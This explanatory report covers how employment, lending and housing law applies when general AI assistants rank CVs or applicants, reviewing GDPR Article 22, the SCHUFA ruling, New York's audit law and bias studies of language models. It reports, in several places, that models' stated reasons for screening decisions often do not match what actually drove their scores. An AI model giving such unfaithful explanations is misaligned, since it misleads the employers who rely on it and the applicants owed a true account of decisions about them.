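# How general AI assistants should handle employment, credit and housing decisions that the law restricts when automated

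## Requests whose legal status changes when a machine makes the judgment

The law closely regulates how employers, lenders and landlords choose among people, and some rules apply only when software makes the choice or contributes substantially to it. For a long time, that meant specialised software. A manager can now get the same kind of judgment from a general assistant, an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that is offered for many tasks rather than built for one kind of decision. A routine office request to such an assistant can break the law. This can be called contextual illegality, where circumstances make an ordinary action unlawful.

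An office manager with one vacancy pastes forty CVs into a general assistant, asks for a score for each, and asks which thirty to reject. If the manager had read the CVs and chosen the thirty personally, the main legal constraint would have been the ban on discrimination. When the assistant does the judging, the employer may owe the applicants a notice, may need an audit that nobody has carried out, or may be doing something the law forbids. Which of these applies depends largely on facts that the request does not contain. Much the same is true for a landlord who pastes in six rental applications, or a loan officer who asks which of the week's borrowers look risky.

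Several parties have a stake in the answer. The manager is the user. The employer usually carries the legal duties, whether or not anyone senior knows that the manager is using an assistant. The AI company supplies the assistant under terms that the user has accepted but probably hasn't read. The forty applicants are the affected persons, a term that covers any applicant, employee, borrower or tenant who is the subject of a decision. Affected persons usually aren't the ones using the assistant.

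An organisation that hands a decision to software remains responsible for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, observes that wherever an AI system makes decisions, an organisation chose to use it for them. American practice seems to be heading the same way. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb notes that courts are letting claims against vendors go forward, as in the case against the HR software company Workday, but that this "doesn't take the employer off the hook for the outcome".

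The forty applicants are absent from the conversation between the manager and the assistant, so they cannot correct employment dates the assistant has misread or explain a two-year gap. Most will never learn that the manager used an assistant. Much of the law on automated decisions tries to make up for this absence by giving the affected person notice, a chance to be heard or a human to appeal to, but the manager may not know that these rights exist.

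The example is realistic. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports on a 2026 survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by the careers site Resume Genius, in which 79% said their companies use AI somewhere in recruitment and 35% said they use it to screen or rank applications. That figure mixes general assistants with specialised products. A survey of more than 1,300 managers by another careers site, Resumebuilder.com, is closer to the example of the forty CVs. CBS News reports that it found managers using tools like ChatGPT for decisions about hiring and firing, with 65% using AI for decisions at work. Both companies sell help with CVs, so the percentages are best read as rough.

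### Three kinds of rule

"Lawful for people, unlawful when automated" is a convenient phrase, but it lumps together rules that work in different ways.

Some rules forbid leaving a decision to a machine, with certain exceptions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. For the forty CVs, such a prohibition does not apply if the manager really makes the thirty rejections, even though the assistant produces the same text either way.

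Other rules allow automated tools on conditions such as an audit, a notice or a right of appeal. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) explains that New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring unless an independent auditor has first carried out a bias audit and candidates have received notice. The audit is a statistical comparison of how the tool treats different groups. Employers must meet conditions like these before using the tool, so a manager who learns of the law after the tool has scored candidates can't satisfy them retroactively.

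Some rules bind people and machines alike but are harder to satisfy when a machine is involved. Whether a loan officer or a program turns down a borrower, an American lender must give the borrower an adverse action notice, the statement that the law requires after an unfavourable decision. Discrimination law works the same way. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) compiles fifty interview questions that US federal law rules out, among them "What are your childcare arrangements?", and the law does not excuse an employer because an assistant picked the question. If the manager then asks for interview questions for the ten remaining applicants, the employer still faces legal risk, though not because of automation as such.

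A neutral rule can be harder to obey when a machine makes the judgment, partly because many such rules depend on somebody knowing the real reason for a decision. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested CV screening by large language models, the technology inside general assistants, and found that the models' decisions often diverged from the justifications they gave. An honest manager who rejects someone for lacking payroll experience can accurately give that as the reason. If an assistant scores the candidate instead, it will also supply a fluent reason, but the manager cannot easily tell whether that reason affected the score.

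The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Putting a human in charge of the decision satisfies a prohibition on solely automated decisions, but it may not make up for a missing audit, and it does not make a discriminatory criterion lawful. The rules also change over time. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the United Kingdom, which inherited Article 22 from the EU, now permits most solely automated decisions by default, provided that the affected person gets information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer in Dublin and an employer in London could therefore paste in the same forty CVs and face two different kinds of rule.

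### How a general assistant differs from a screening tool

The law's treatment of the recruitment software that employers have bought for years is a poor guide to how it would treat an assistant doing the same job, because the circumstances surrounding their use differ.

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examines a purpose-built recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat. A separate module then scores each answer independently, computes a weighted total, and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The company behind the tool had declared that it was meant to support recruiters, not make hiring decisions, and had classed it as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which attaches special duties to that label. The company had also written extensive documentation and run statistical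 tests on the most used scoring models, which showed no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity. A recruiter who doubted a ranking could open a candidate's file and see the score for each question.

Hardly any of this exists for the forty CVs. The assistant has no fixed use, so only the manager has stated its purpose here, in one sentence that may not say what a good applicant looks like. The chat history records the prompt and the answer, but no auditor has tested whether this prompt, with this model, treats women and men differently. Any such test would lose much of its value if the manager reworded the request.

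Roy and colleagues rightly argue that fitness for screening is a property of a configured system, including its rules, prompts, permissions and form of output, and not of the language model alone. Their experiments show how much the configuration matters. They gave four open-weight models 210 CVs written for fourteen jobs, with known qualifications added or removed, and asked for judgments in six forms. When comparing two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of the models were more likely to choose a weaker CV placed second than a stronger one placed first. Rankings of four CVs also changed with the order in which the CVs were presented.

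Scores reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but still shortlisted the applicant every time they asked for a yes or no. However, the score that best separated a model's "shortlist" from its "reject" ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the model, so "reject everyone under 60" would be a different policy in each. The study didn't test pasting forty CVs into a chat window, so the size of the order effect there is unknown, but a manager who pastes them in alphabetical order has no grounds to assume that the order doesn't affect the results.

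Specialised products do not necessarily judge people well. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently from one attempt to the next. It also found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even when the AI-written CVs left out obvious information. In the municipality's tool, recruiters could not edit the scores, and the interface did not disclose that outside human assessors had produced some of them. But the company behind a purpose-built tool has committed itself in writing to a use and a set of tests, and a customer or regulator can hold it to account for both.

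A general assistant also has very little information about where a decision applies or how its output will be used. Location is the more obvious problem, because New York's law depends on where the job is, and its notice requirement on where the candidate lives, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The CVs may well show home addresses, but they will not show where the job is, and the manager is unlikely to mention something they take for granted. A recruitment platform can establish such facts when the customer signs up.

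The assistant also cannot tell from the request how the manager will use the scores. The manager may read all forty CVs and use the scores as a check, or may delete thirty of them without reading them. Several of the rules above depend on which of these happens.

### From informing to carrying out

"Using AI to hire" can mean many things, so it helps to divide the work into steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each to a different degree. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies the same division to current AI systems and describes arrangements in which the AI does the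 analysis and the person in charge makes the decision.

A legal rule may cover a machine that makes the final decision to reject someone but not one that only proposes the rejection. Legal analysis therefore needs to split decision selection into two steps, proposing a decision and making it, which brings the total to five.

| Step | What the assistant does with the forty CVs | What the manager still does |
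|---|---|---|
| Informing | Explains what a bookkeeping certificate on one CV involves, or lists the qualifications each applicant states | Compares the applicants and chooses |
| Analysing | Checks each CV against the job's requirements and scores the match | Judges how much the scores should count, and chooses |
| Recommending | Names thirty applicants to reject and gives reasons | Accepts the list, changes it or throws it out |
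| Deciding | Produces a list of thirty that the employer treats as final | Nothing that could alter the result |
| Carrying out | Sends thirty rejection emails, or marks thirty records as closed | Perhaps made every decision beforehand, perhaps none |

The last row follows from treating the functions separately, though it may look odd. A manager who has read all forty CVs, chosen the thirty and then asked the assistant to write and send the emails has automated the clerical work but not the judgment. An AI agent that scores applicants and rejects them before a person has read anything, a practice Giella describes among employers today, does both.

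The line between recommending and deciding is hard to draw because the assistant's output can be identical in both cases. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank employee who decides whether to grant a loan based on an AI system's credit assessment. Formally, that decision is only partly automated, but the employee may lack the time, context or skill to do anything except approve what the system proposes. Many of the risks of discrimination are then the same as in a fully automated decision.

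Analysis can also feed directly into a decision. Roy and colleagues point out that a shortlist recommendation may still need a person's approval, while a table of each applicant's qualifications may feed a rule that selects people automatically. Suppose the manager asks only for such a table, then filters the spreadsheet to hide everyone without a degree. This excludes thirty people, even though the assistant never recommended rejecting anyone. It is also hard to tell analysis from decisions in surveys of managers. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) points out that managers who reported using AI in the Resumebuilder.com survey might be organising data for performance reviews or asking a chatbot for the verdict.

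In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale raise five problems in applying Article 22 to processes with several stages. One is that the decision may be automated for only some of the people concerned, as could happen with the forty CVs. Suppose the manager takes the assistant's list, carefully reads the ten favoured CVs, interviews all ten people and hires one. A human made a considered choice about whom to hire, but the other thirty applicants were screened out by the assistant alone, because the manager never opened their CVs.

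## Why the law treats a machine's judgment differently from a person's

People often reject applicants carelessly too, so rules that apply only to machines need a justification beyond the harm of careless rejection. If the manager had skimmed each of the forty CVs for ten seconds and rejected thirty people on a hunch, those thirty would have received no more consideration than the assistant gave them.

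Writers offer four main justifications for treating a machine's judgment differently: a machine repeats its errors at scale, its reasons are opaque, nobody answers for the outcome, and being judged by a machine offends human dignity. In the leading sceptical treatment, *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) points out that people choose a machine's training data and its goal, so in a loose sense nearly every machine decision is already human. A right to a human decision therefore means something only if it requires a person's judgment after the machine has classified someone. Huq concludes that this extra judgment would not, in general, make things better.

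Huq was writing about governments, which use predictive tools for matters like bail and welfare, so the argument needs checking before anyone applies it to a private employer using a chat assistant. Its standard of comparison still applies, however. *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, stresses that the case for such a right depends on how machines compare with human decision-makers. That comparison must be with real people, including their hunches.

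### One error, repeated

A flawed program can harm more people than a prejudiced manager because it can affect applicants everywhere it is used. Within a single organisation, the difference may be small. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that developed a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, based on admission decisions from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, but the selectors whose decisions it copied seem to have done the same.

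The argument is much stronger when many organisations use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) retells the case of Kyle Behm, whom one employer after another turned down. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and scored him lower for it.

The argument based on such cases is that if every firm screens with one algorithm, the same people fail everywhere. They could reasonably reject that arrangement as a whole if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce this total exclusion and not just shift it onto others. This condition matters because thirty of the forty applicants will lose whoever does the choosing. The objection is to a system in which the same thirty also lose at the next firm.

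If twenty firms each interviewed a quarter of their applicants and chose independently, an applicant's chance of being turned down by all twenty would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. Real choices are correlated because some applicants are better than others, but shared software makes them more correlated, which raises the chance that the same person is rejected everywhere.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) followed the same applicants across several employers that used models from pymetrics, a supplier of hiring assessments. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so anyone rejected at one company was automatically rejected at any other that used the same model. Some applicants failed everywhere they applied, even under realistic assumptions about how widely people apply.

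This can happen even when firms don't all use the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a simulation in which twenty firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, and about a fifth of the applicants got no interview at any firm. That share rose only a little when all the firms used models from one company, but much more when they all used the same model. The simulation gave every firm the same job description and did not measure whether the excluded applicants suited the job, so a sensible recruiter would probably have turned down some of them too.

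The premise about scale therefore holds, but the danger comes from many employers relying on similar models. Putting a person in charge of decisions at one employer helps only if that person sometimes goes against the model's ranking.

### How fairly people judge

The obvious objection to all four arguments is that people are biased, opaque and inconsistent too. Kline, Rose and Walters measured the bias in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) by sending more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the average rate for Black applicants.

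Companies differed widely from the average. The fifth of companies with the widest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a statistical threshold that allows for about one mistake among the 23. Men and women did equally well on average only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

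Some of these employers presumably used screening software, so the study measures whole hiring processes, not just human judgment. But the gaps were similar across the outside suppliers that ran the companies' hiring websites, which suggests that software did not cause the differences between companies.

The study gives some support to both sides. Companies that handled applicants centrally had much smaller racial gaps, which supports using consistent procedures, and a well-configured program can supply them. But the worst discrimination was concentrated in certain companies, so an applicant treated unfairly by one could hope for better treatment at another. Applicants would lose that chance if every company used the same biased model.

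### How fairly language models judge

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the same design to language models. For about 6,000 real job postings, they created pairs of fictitious candidates who were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. They asked fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen, and the models had to answer "yes" or "no". Each model judged 24,024 such pairs, and thirteen also judged 48,048 pairs that differed by gender.

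The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, had almost the same racial gap as the employers. None of the later models significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows a selection.

| Who judged | Racial gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 108 US employers, in the experiment by Kline and colleagues | 2.1 in favour of White names | No significant average gap |
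| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 in favour of White names | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | 5.8 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No significant gap | No significant gap |

On this evidence, a recent model may well treat Black and White names more evenly than the average large American employer does. A preference for Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment, as Gao and colleagues say.

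A model could also show no average racial gap and still reject thousands of people over their names. In 3,643 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, about 15% of the total, Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers. The researchers had set the models to answer without random variation, so the name alone changed the result. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because some favoured the Black name and others the White one.

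*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which nine general-purpose models scored roughly 10,000 real pairings of a candidate and a job, with names and other personal details removed from the CVs. The researchers counted a score above the model's median as a selection, and compared racial groups by impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. American regulators' "four-fifths rule" treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The lowest ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.640 with o3-mini to 0.809 with DeepSeek R1. Match Score, a specialised product, had a lowest ratio of 0.957 and also predicted more accurately which candidates employers would take forward. The researchers work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score.

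The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they measured different things. Gao and colleagues changed only the name, so they tested whether a model reacts to race as such. Anzenberg and colleagues hid the names and compared real people with different education and experience, so their ratios reflect those differences as well as any bias in how a model weighs them. The ratios also depend on which groups are compared. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 is between Native American and Asian candidates. The model selected 65.9% of Black candidates and 68.5% of White ones, a ratio of 0.96. An employer could therefore use a model that passes a test with swapped names and still produce a shortlist that breaches the four-fifths rule.

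Results on gender are even less settled. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) notes that some studies find models discriminating against women and others find the reverse. Some researchers suspect the cause is the later training that companies use to shape a model's behaviour, while others find that the original training text matters most.

Asking models for their opinions is a poor substitute for testing how they judge applicants. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models opposing statements about workplace topics in twelve languages and collected 43,200 responses. All ten models' responses favoured female managers, older workers and the view that candidates with an employment gap are equally capable. They also favoured AI-assisted hiring over hiring by humans alone. But a model that endorses the statement about employment gaps might still mark down a CV that has one, which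 the study did not test.

These studies all concern hiring. For lending, Gao and colleagues cite 2022 research by Fuster and others on an earlier generation of machine-learning models. Those models predicted more accurately than older methods but widened disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more than others from the better predictions. The research is a warning about credit decisions in general, but it doesn't measure how an assistant would judge the week's borrowers or six rental applications.

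### Reasons, and somebody to answer for them

Huq rejects the argument from opacity, which assumes that we can tell why a person made a decision but not why a machine did. People's minds are opaque too, and courts need elaborate rules of evidence to assess what people say. Machines have one advantage, since a researcher can change a single detail of a case and run it again. Gao and colleagues did this thousands of times with each model, which no employer could do with a manager.

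Such tests reveal patterns, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. The applicant or a court can question the manager and check the answer against the CV. The manager may be insincere or mistaken, but an assistant's explanation is no safer to rely on, since Roy and colleagues found that models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions.

Huq also argues that machine decisions do rest on reasons, which people supplied earlier when they chose the training data and the goal. That is a fair reply for a purpose-built tool, but it fails for the forty CVs, where the only design is the manager's one-sentence prompt.

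The real objection to automated decisions may be about the decision-maker's conduct. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they judge, and that using an opaque system can breach those duties. For example, a manager who cannot tell what produced an applicant's score can hardly claim to have considered the applicant.

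An appeal to a person can correct a machine's mistake, but Huq suggests that the money spent on appeals would be better spent on improving the system for everyone. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq contrasts her with an invented Elizabeth Taylor, whom the machine correctly turned down and who appeals anyway. A reviewer cannot easily tell the two apart, and people with money and know-how are more likely to appeal. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a statistical risk tool made its predictions less accurate.

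Those studies, however, concern tools that statisticians had checked against real outcomes. Nobody has checked the manager's prompt this way, so it has no established accuracy that a reviewer could reduce. Many appeals would also correct factual errors, such as an employment date the assistant misread, rather than dispute a prediction.

Appeals can also coexist with improvements to the system. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions alongside system-wide regulation. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further by recommending that groups have a right to contest AI systems. A group right would partly answer Huq's objection that scattered individuals cannot correct a fault in the system.

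Of the four claims, the claim that nobody is responsible for the outcome describes the law least accurately. The employer remains responsible. Gao and colleagues report that in the Workday case, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the supplier must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

People affected by a decision can hardly hold anyone to account for it if they do not know a machine made it. Notices and records address this problem better than a nominal human reviewer, who may defer to the software. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), uses Karen Yeung's phrase "moral crumple zones" for reviewers who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

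### Being judged by a machine

Susienka's own argument is about dignity. It starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which everyone is owed simply as a moral agent. When a decision can change someone's life, Susienka argues, this respect requires another person to "bear the moral weight" by endorsing the judgment for that individual, aware of what it will mean for them. An AI system cannot do that, so in Susienka's view, handing over the decision wrongs the person even if the machine is right and human experts would have decided the same way.

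The argument depends mostly on the step from respect to bearing the weight. Susienka defends that step with the examples of judges and doctors, who already have duties to the defendant or patient in front of them. A manager has no such relationship with forty strangers. It would be odd to say that a manager who gave each CV ten seconds showed the thirty recognition respect, and if they didn't receive it, the presence of a human was not what mattered. The argument fits better where a relationship exists, as when an employer dismisses someone after twelve years or a landlord decides whether to evict a family.

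Susienka also objects to judging people by statistics, and says that a person deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". Huq replies that people generalise too, and that a machine can take individual evidence into account. But Huq does see a difference between predicting and blaming. If a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time, a friend who walks past and sees blue would have noticed if it had been another colour, while the owner, who is out and knows only the odds, would not. Odds can be good enough for a forecast, such as whether an applicant will do the job well. They are a worse basis for finding that an employee falsified last month's expenses, because they would point to the same person whether or not it happened. Even so, Huq does not think this justifies a general right to a human decision.

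Huq also distrusts the word "dignity", because people use it to mean so many things. He suggests that some welfare claimants might feel less humiliated dealing with a machine than with an official. That is plausible, and the possibility that people want different things is a reason to give them a choice.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise defending machines by pointing to human failings, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, conceding that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element. Hiring is largely a matter of prediction, and Huq lists it among the decisions that machines could feasibly make. Whether to give a tenant in arrears another month is much more of a moral question.

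### What would justify a ban

Only the argument from dignity supports a ban that would remain justified however much the technology improved. Susienka makes this claim only for some high-stakes decisions and would let the public decide which ones. Dismissals and evictions are good candidates, but the initial screening of CVs is a doubtful one. Huq's concession about ethical judgments could also support a ban, but a less durable one, because the concession rests on what machines could do in 2020.

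The other arguments support conditions on automated decisions. If the problem is hidden reasons or missing accountability, the remedy is to require notice, records and a way to contest the result. Under the general test in *Algorithms & Autonomy*, a decision system is justifiable to the extent that the people subject to it can reasonably endorse it, given its reliability, who is responsible for it, what is at stake and how its burdens are distributed. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in Article 22 "has failed on all counts", but still looks for ways to involve people before and after the automated decision and in overseeing the system.

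Huq, the leading critic of a right to a human decision, tentatively proposes replacing it with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would require at least sound training data and performance that meets the industry's usual standards. The scoring of the forty CVs would fail that test, since nobody knows how well this prompt picks out good applicants. Huq's proposal therefore gives the manager a good reason not to rely on the scores, at least until somebody has tested them.

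If models became measurably fairer than people, the argument from group bias would weaken and could even favor using models, because requiring a human would then mean accepting more discrimination. The evidence on names already suggests that some models are fairer, but the evidence on real applicants does not. The dignity argument would be unaffected. The danger of total exclusion might grow, because employers would have strong reason to adopt the fairest model, and anyone it misjudged would have nowhere else to apply.

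## Decisions made solely by machine under European and British data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018 and covers far more than automated decisions. A CV is personal data, so an employer needs a legal basis just to paste one into an assistant. Article 22 adds a restriction on decisions made solely by machine. In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) find that the law as a whole shows a clear policy preference for keeping humans in the loop, which Article 22 expresses most plainly. A breach can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though fines that large are meant for serious wrongdoing.

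### What Article 22 covers

Three conditions must hold together for Article 22 to apply: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision". A rejection is clearly one, but it is less clear whether a score or a place in a ranking is. The test for "solely" is whether a person had real influence on the outcome for the individual. It cannot be whether any human was involved, because someone always starts the software, and here the manager typed the prompt. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an employer cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply whatever the software produces. How much review is enough is a separate and large question.

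The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law) give the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without human intervention as examples of decisions with a significant effect. An assistant's rejection of thirty job applicants would therefore have such an effect, but suggesting the order in which to interview ten people the manager has already chosen probably would not.

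Even when all three conditions hold, the decision is lawful in three cases. One is when it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person. The authorities read "necessary" strictly, so automation doesn't qualify if a less intrusive method would work. Their guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need a machine to draw up a shortlist. That reasoning doesn't extend to an employer with forty CVs, which a person could read in an afternoon.

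A decision is also lawful if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because an applicant can hardly refuse a prospective employer. According to Hoofnagle and colleagues, the GDPR casts doubt on "take it or leave it" consent, and its conditions for valid consent cannot be met in many contexts.

An employer who relies on the contract or on consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must include the safeguards.

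The GDPR also limits the use of "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and trade union membership. A solely automated decision may not be based on them unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Contractual necessity is not enough. CVs often contain such information, for example a post as union representative, a year of voluntary work for a church, or a gap that the applicant explains by an illness. The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which reveal these things only indirectly also count. If an assistant scores an applicant after reading the whole CV, the manager would struggle to show that none of this information affected the score.

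### A prohibition, or a right that somebody must invoke

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions, and it appears in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object to processing. Some lawyers therefore read it as a right that has no effect until someone invokes it. On that reading, the employer could let the assistant reject all thirty applicants and wait for complaints.

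The other reading, which treats Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, fits the text better. If people had to invoke the right, someone who had never heard of it would get no safeguards, while someone who had explicitly consented to the automated decision would get human intervention and a right to contest the decision. The authorities' guidelines treated Article 22 as a ban, and in December 2023 the Court of Justice did the same in SCHUFA (C-634/21), calling it a prohibition in principle that nobody needs to invoke individually. This matters a good deal for the forty CVs, because the thirty applicants do not know they have anything to object to.

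### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the number and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

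The Court rejected that argument. It held that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. Whether it significantly affected the person was a harder question, because calculating a score does not in itself deny anyone a loan. The Court relied on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases when a consumer applied for a loan. It concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score to set up, carry out or end a contract, the score significantly affects the person, and producing it is itself an automated decision.

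The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the lender could not give one because it would not know how the agency had arrived at the score.

An assistant's ranking of CVs shares most of the features that mattered in SCHUFA. It uses personal data to predict how someone will perform, which the GDPR calls profiling, and a low rank can keep the person from getting a job. Whether the manager draws strongly on the ranking is a question of fact. If the thirty people rejected are exactly the thirty whom the assistant ranked lowest, that is strong evidence that the manager did.

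The one real difference is that SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas the employer both obtains the ranking and acts on it. The applicant can therefore always ask the employer about the decision, and the gap in protection that concerned the Court does not arise. An employer could argue that the ruling covers only outside scoring agencies, and that within one organisation the only decision is the manager's rejection. This may be right, but it helps the employer little, because the rejection itself was solely automated if the manager merely followed the list.

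The argument has more weight for a manager who reads all forty CVs but still gives the scores great influence. Taken literally, "draws strongly" would cover that manager and much of what vendors sell as decision support. But the Court relied on a narrower finding, about lenders who almost always followed the score. A reading tied to that finding would exclude a manager who regularly departs from the ranking. However, the Zuiderveen Borgesius study gives a reason not to require too much reliance on the score before the law applies. People may follow a computer's advice partly to reduce their own responsibility, and such people will seldom admit how closely they followed it.

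### The explanation an applicant can demand

Anyone subject to a decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which then resisted explaining the result.

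The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed account of every step in the computation satisfies that duty, because the customer could not use either to contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how far different data would have changed the outcome. If a company cites trade secrets or other people's privacy, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

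An assistant will produce a concise and intelligible reason for every applicant on request, but the standard also requires that reason to reflect how the decision was "actually" made. Roy and colleagues found a mismatch between models' reasons and their decisions, so an employer who simply forwards the assistant's reason may be passing on an explanation that is clear but false.

The employer could better explain the result by following the Court's suggestion about changed data. If the assistant's stated reason was a lack of payroll experience, the employer could add that experience to the CV, run the same prompt again and see whether the applicant ranks higher. This would require the exact prompt, the model version and all forty CVs in their original order, which most managers do not keep. If the answers vary, one run would not be enough. Where an applicant's rank depended on the other thirty-nine,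 a full explanation would also involve their data, and the Court wants an authority or a judge to settle that kind of conflict.

### Whose decision it is when an employee uses a chatbot

These duties fall on the controller, which the GDPR defines as whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing. An employee who handles personal data at work normally acts for the employer and is not a controller. The manager is filling the employer's vacancy, so the employer is the controller, even if it never knew about or approved the assistant. The manager personally becomes a controller only if they use the CVs for private ends, such as looking up a neighbour's salary history. Even then, the employer may still be responsible for lax security.

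The AI company's legal role depends on the type of account. Under a typical business contract, it is a processor, which handles the data on the employer's instructions. With a personal account, it may also keep conversations for its own purposes, such as training models, and it is a controller for those purposes. If it does, the employer has disclosed forty people's CVs to another organisation and needs a legal basis for that disclosure too. The AI company does not choose the purpose of the ranking in either case, unlike SCHUFA, which had designed its score for lenders.

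The GDPR does not apply to a private individual's "purely personal or household activity". The recitals exclude anything connected with a professional or commercial activity from this exemption, and the Court has read it narrowly, refusing it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Someone who asks an assistant which of six people would make the best flatmate is probably exempt. A landlord who pastes in six rental applications is not, even with only one flat, because renting out property is a commercial activity. A parent choosing a babysitter is harder to classify, because the purpose is domestic but the parent is also hiring someone. The exemption does not cover the AI company, even when it covers the user.

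### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The GDPR amendments are still a proposal. A separate AI omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, is already in force. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports its final approval by the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments.

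The Commission's text, which is the baseline in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. It would also let an employer or lender rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have made the decision instead.

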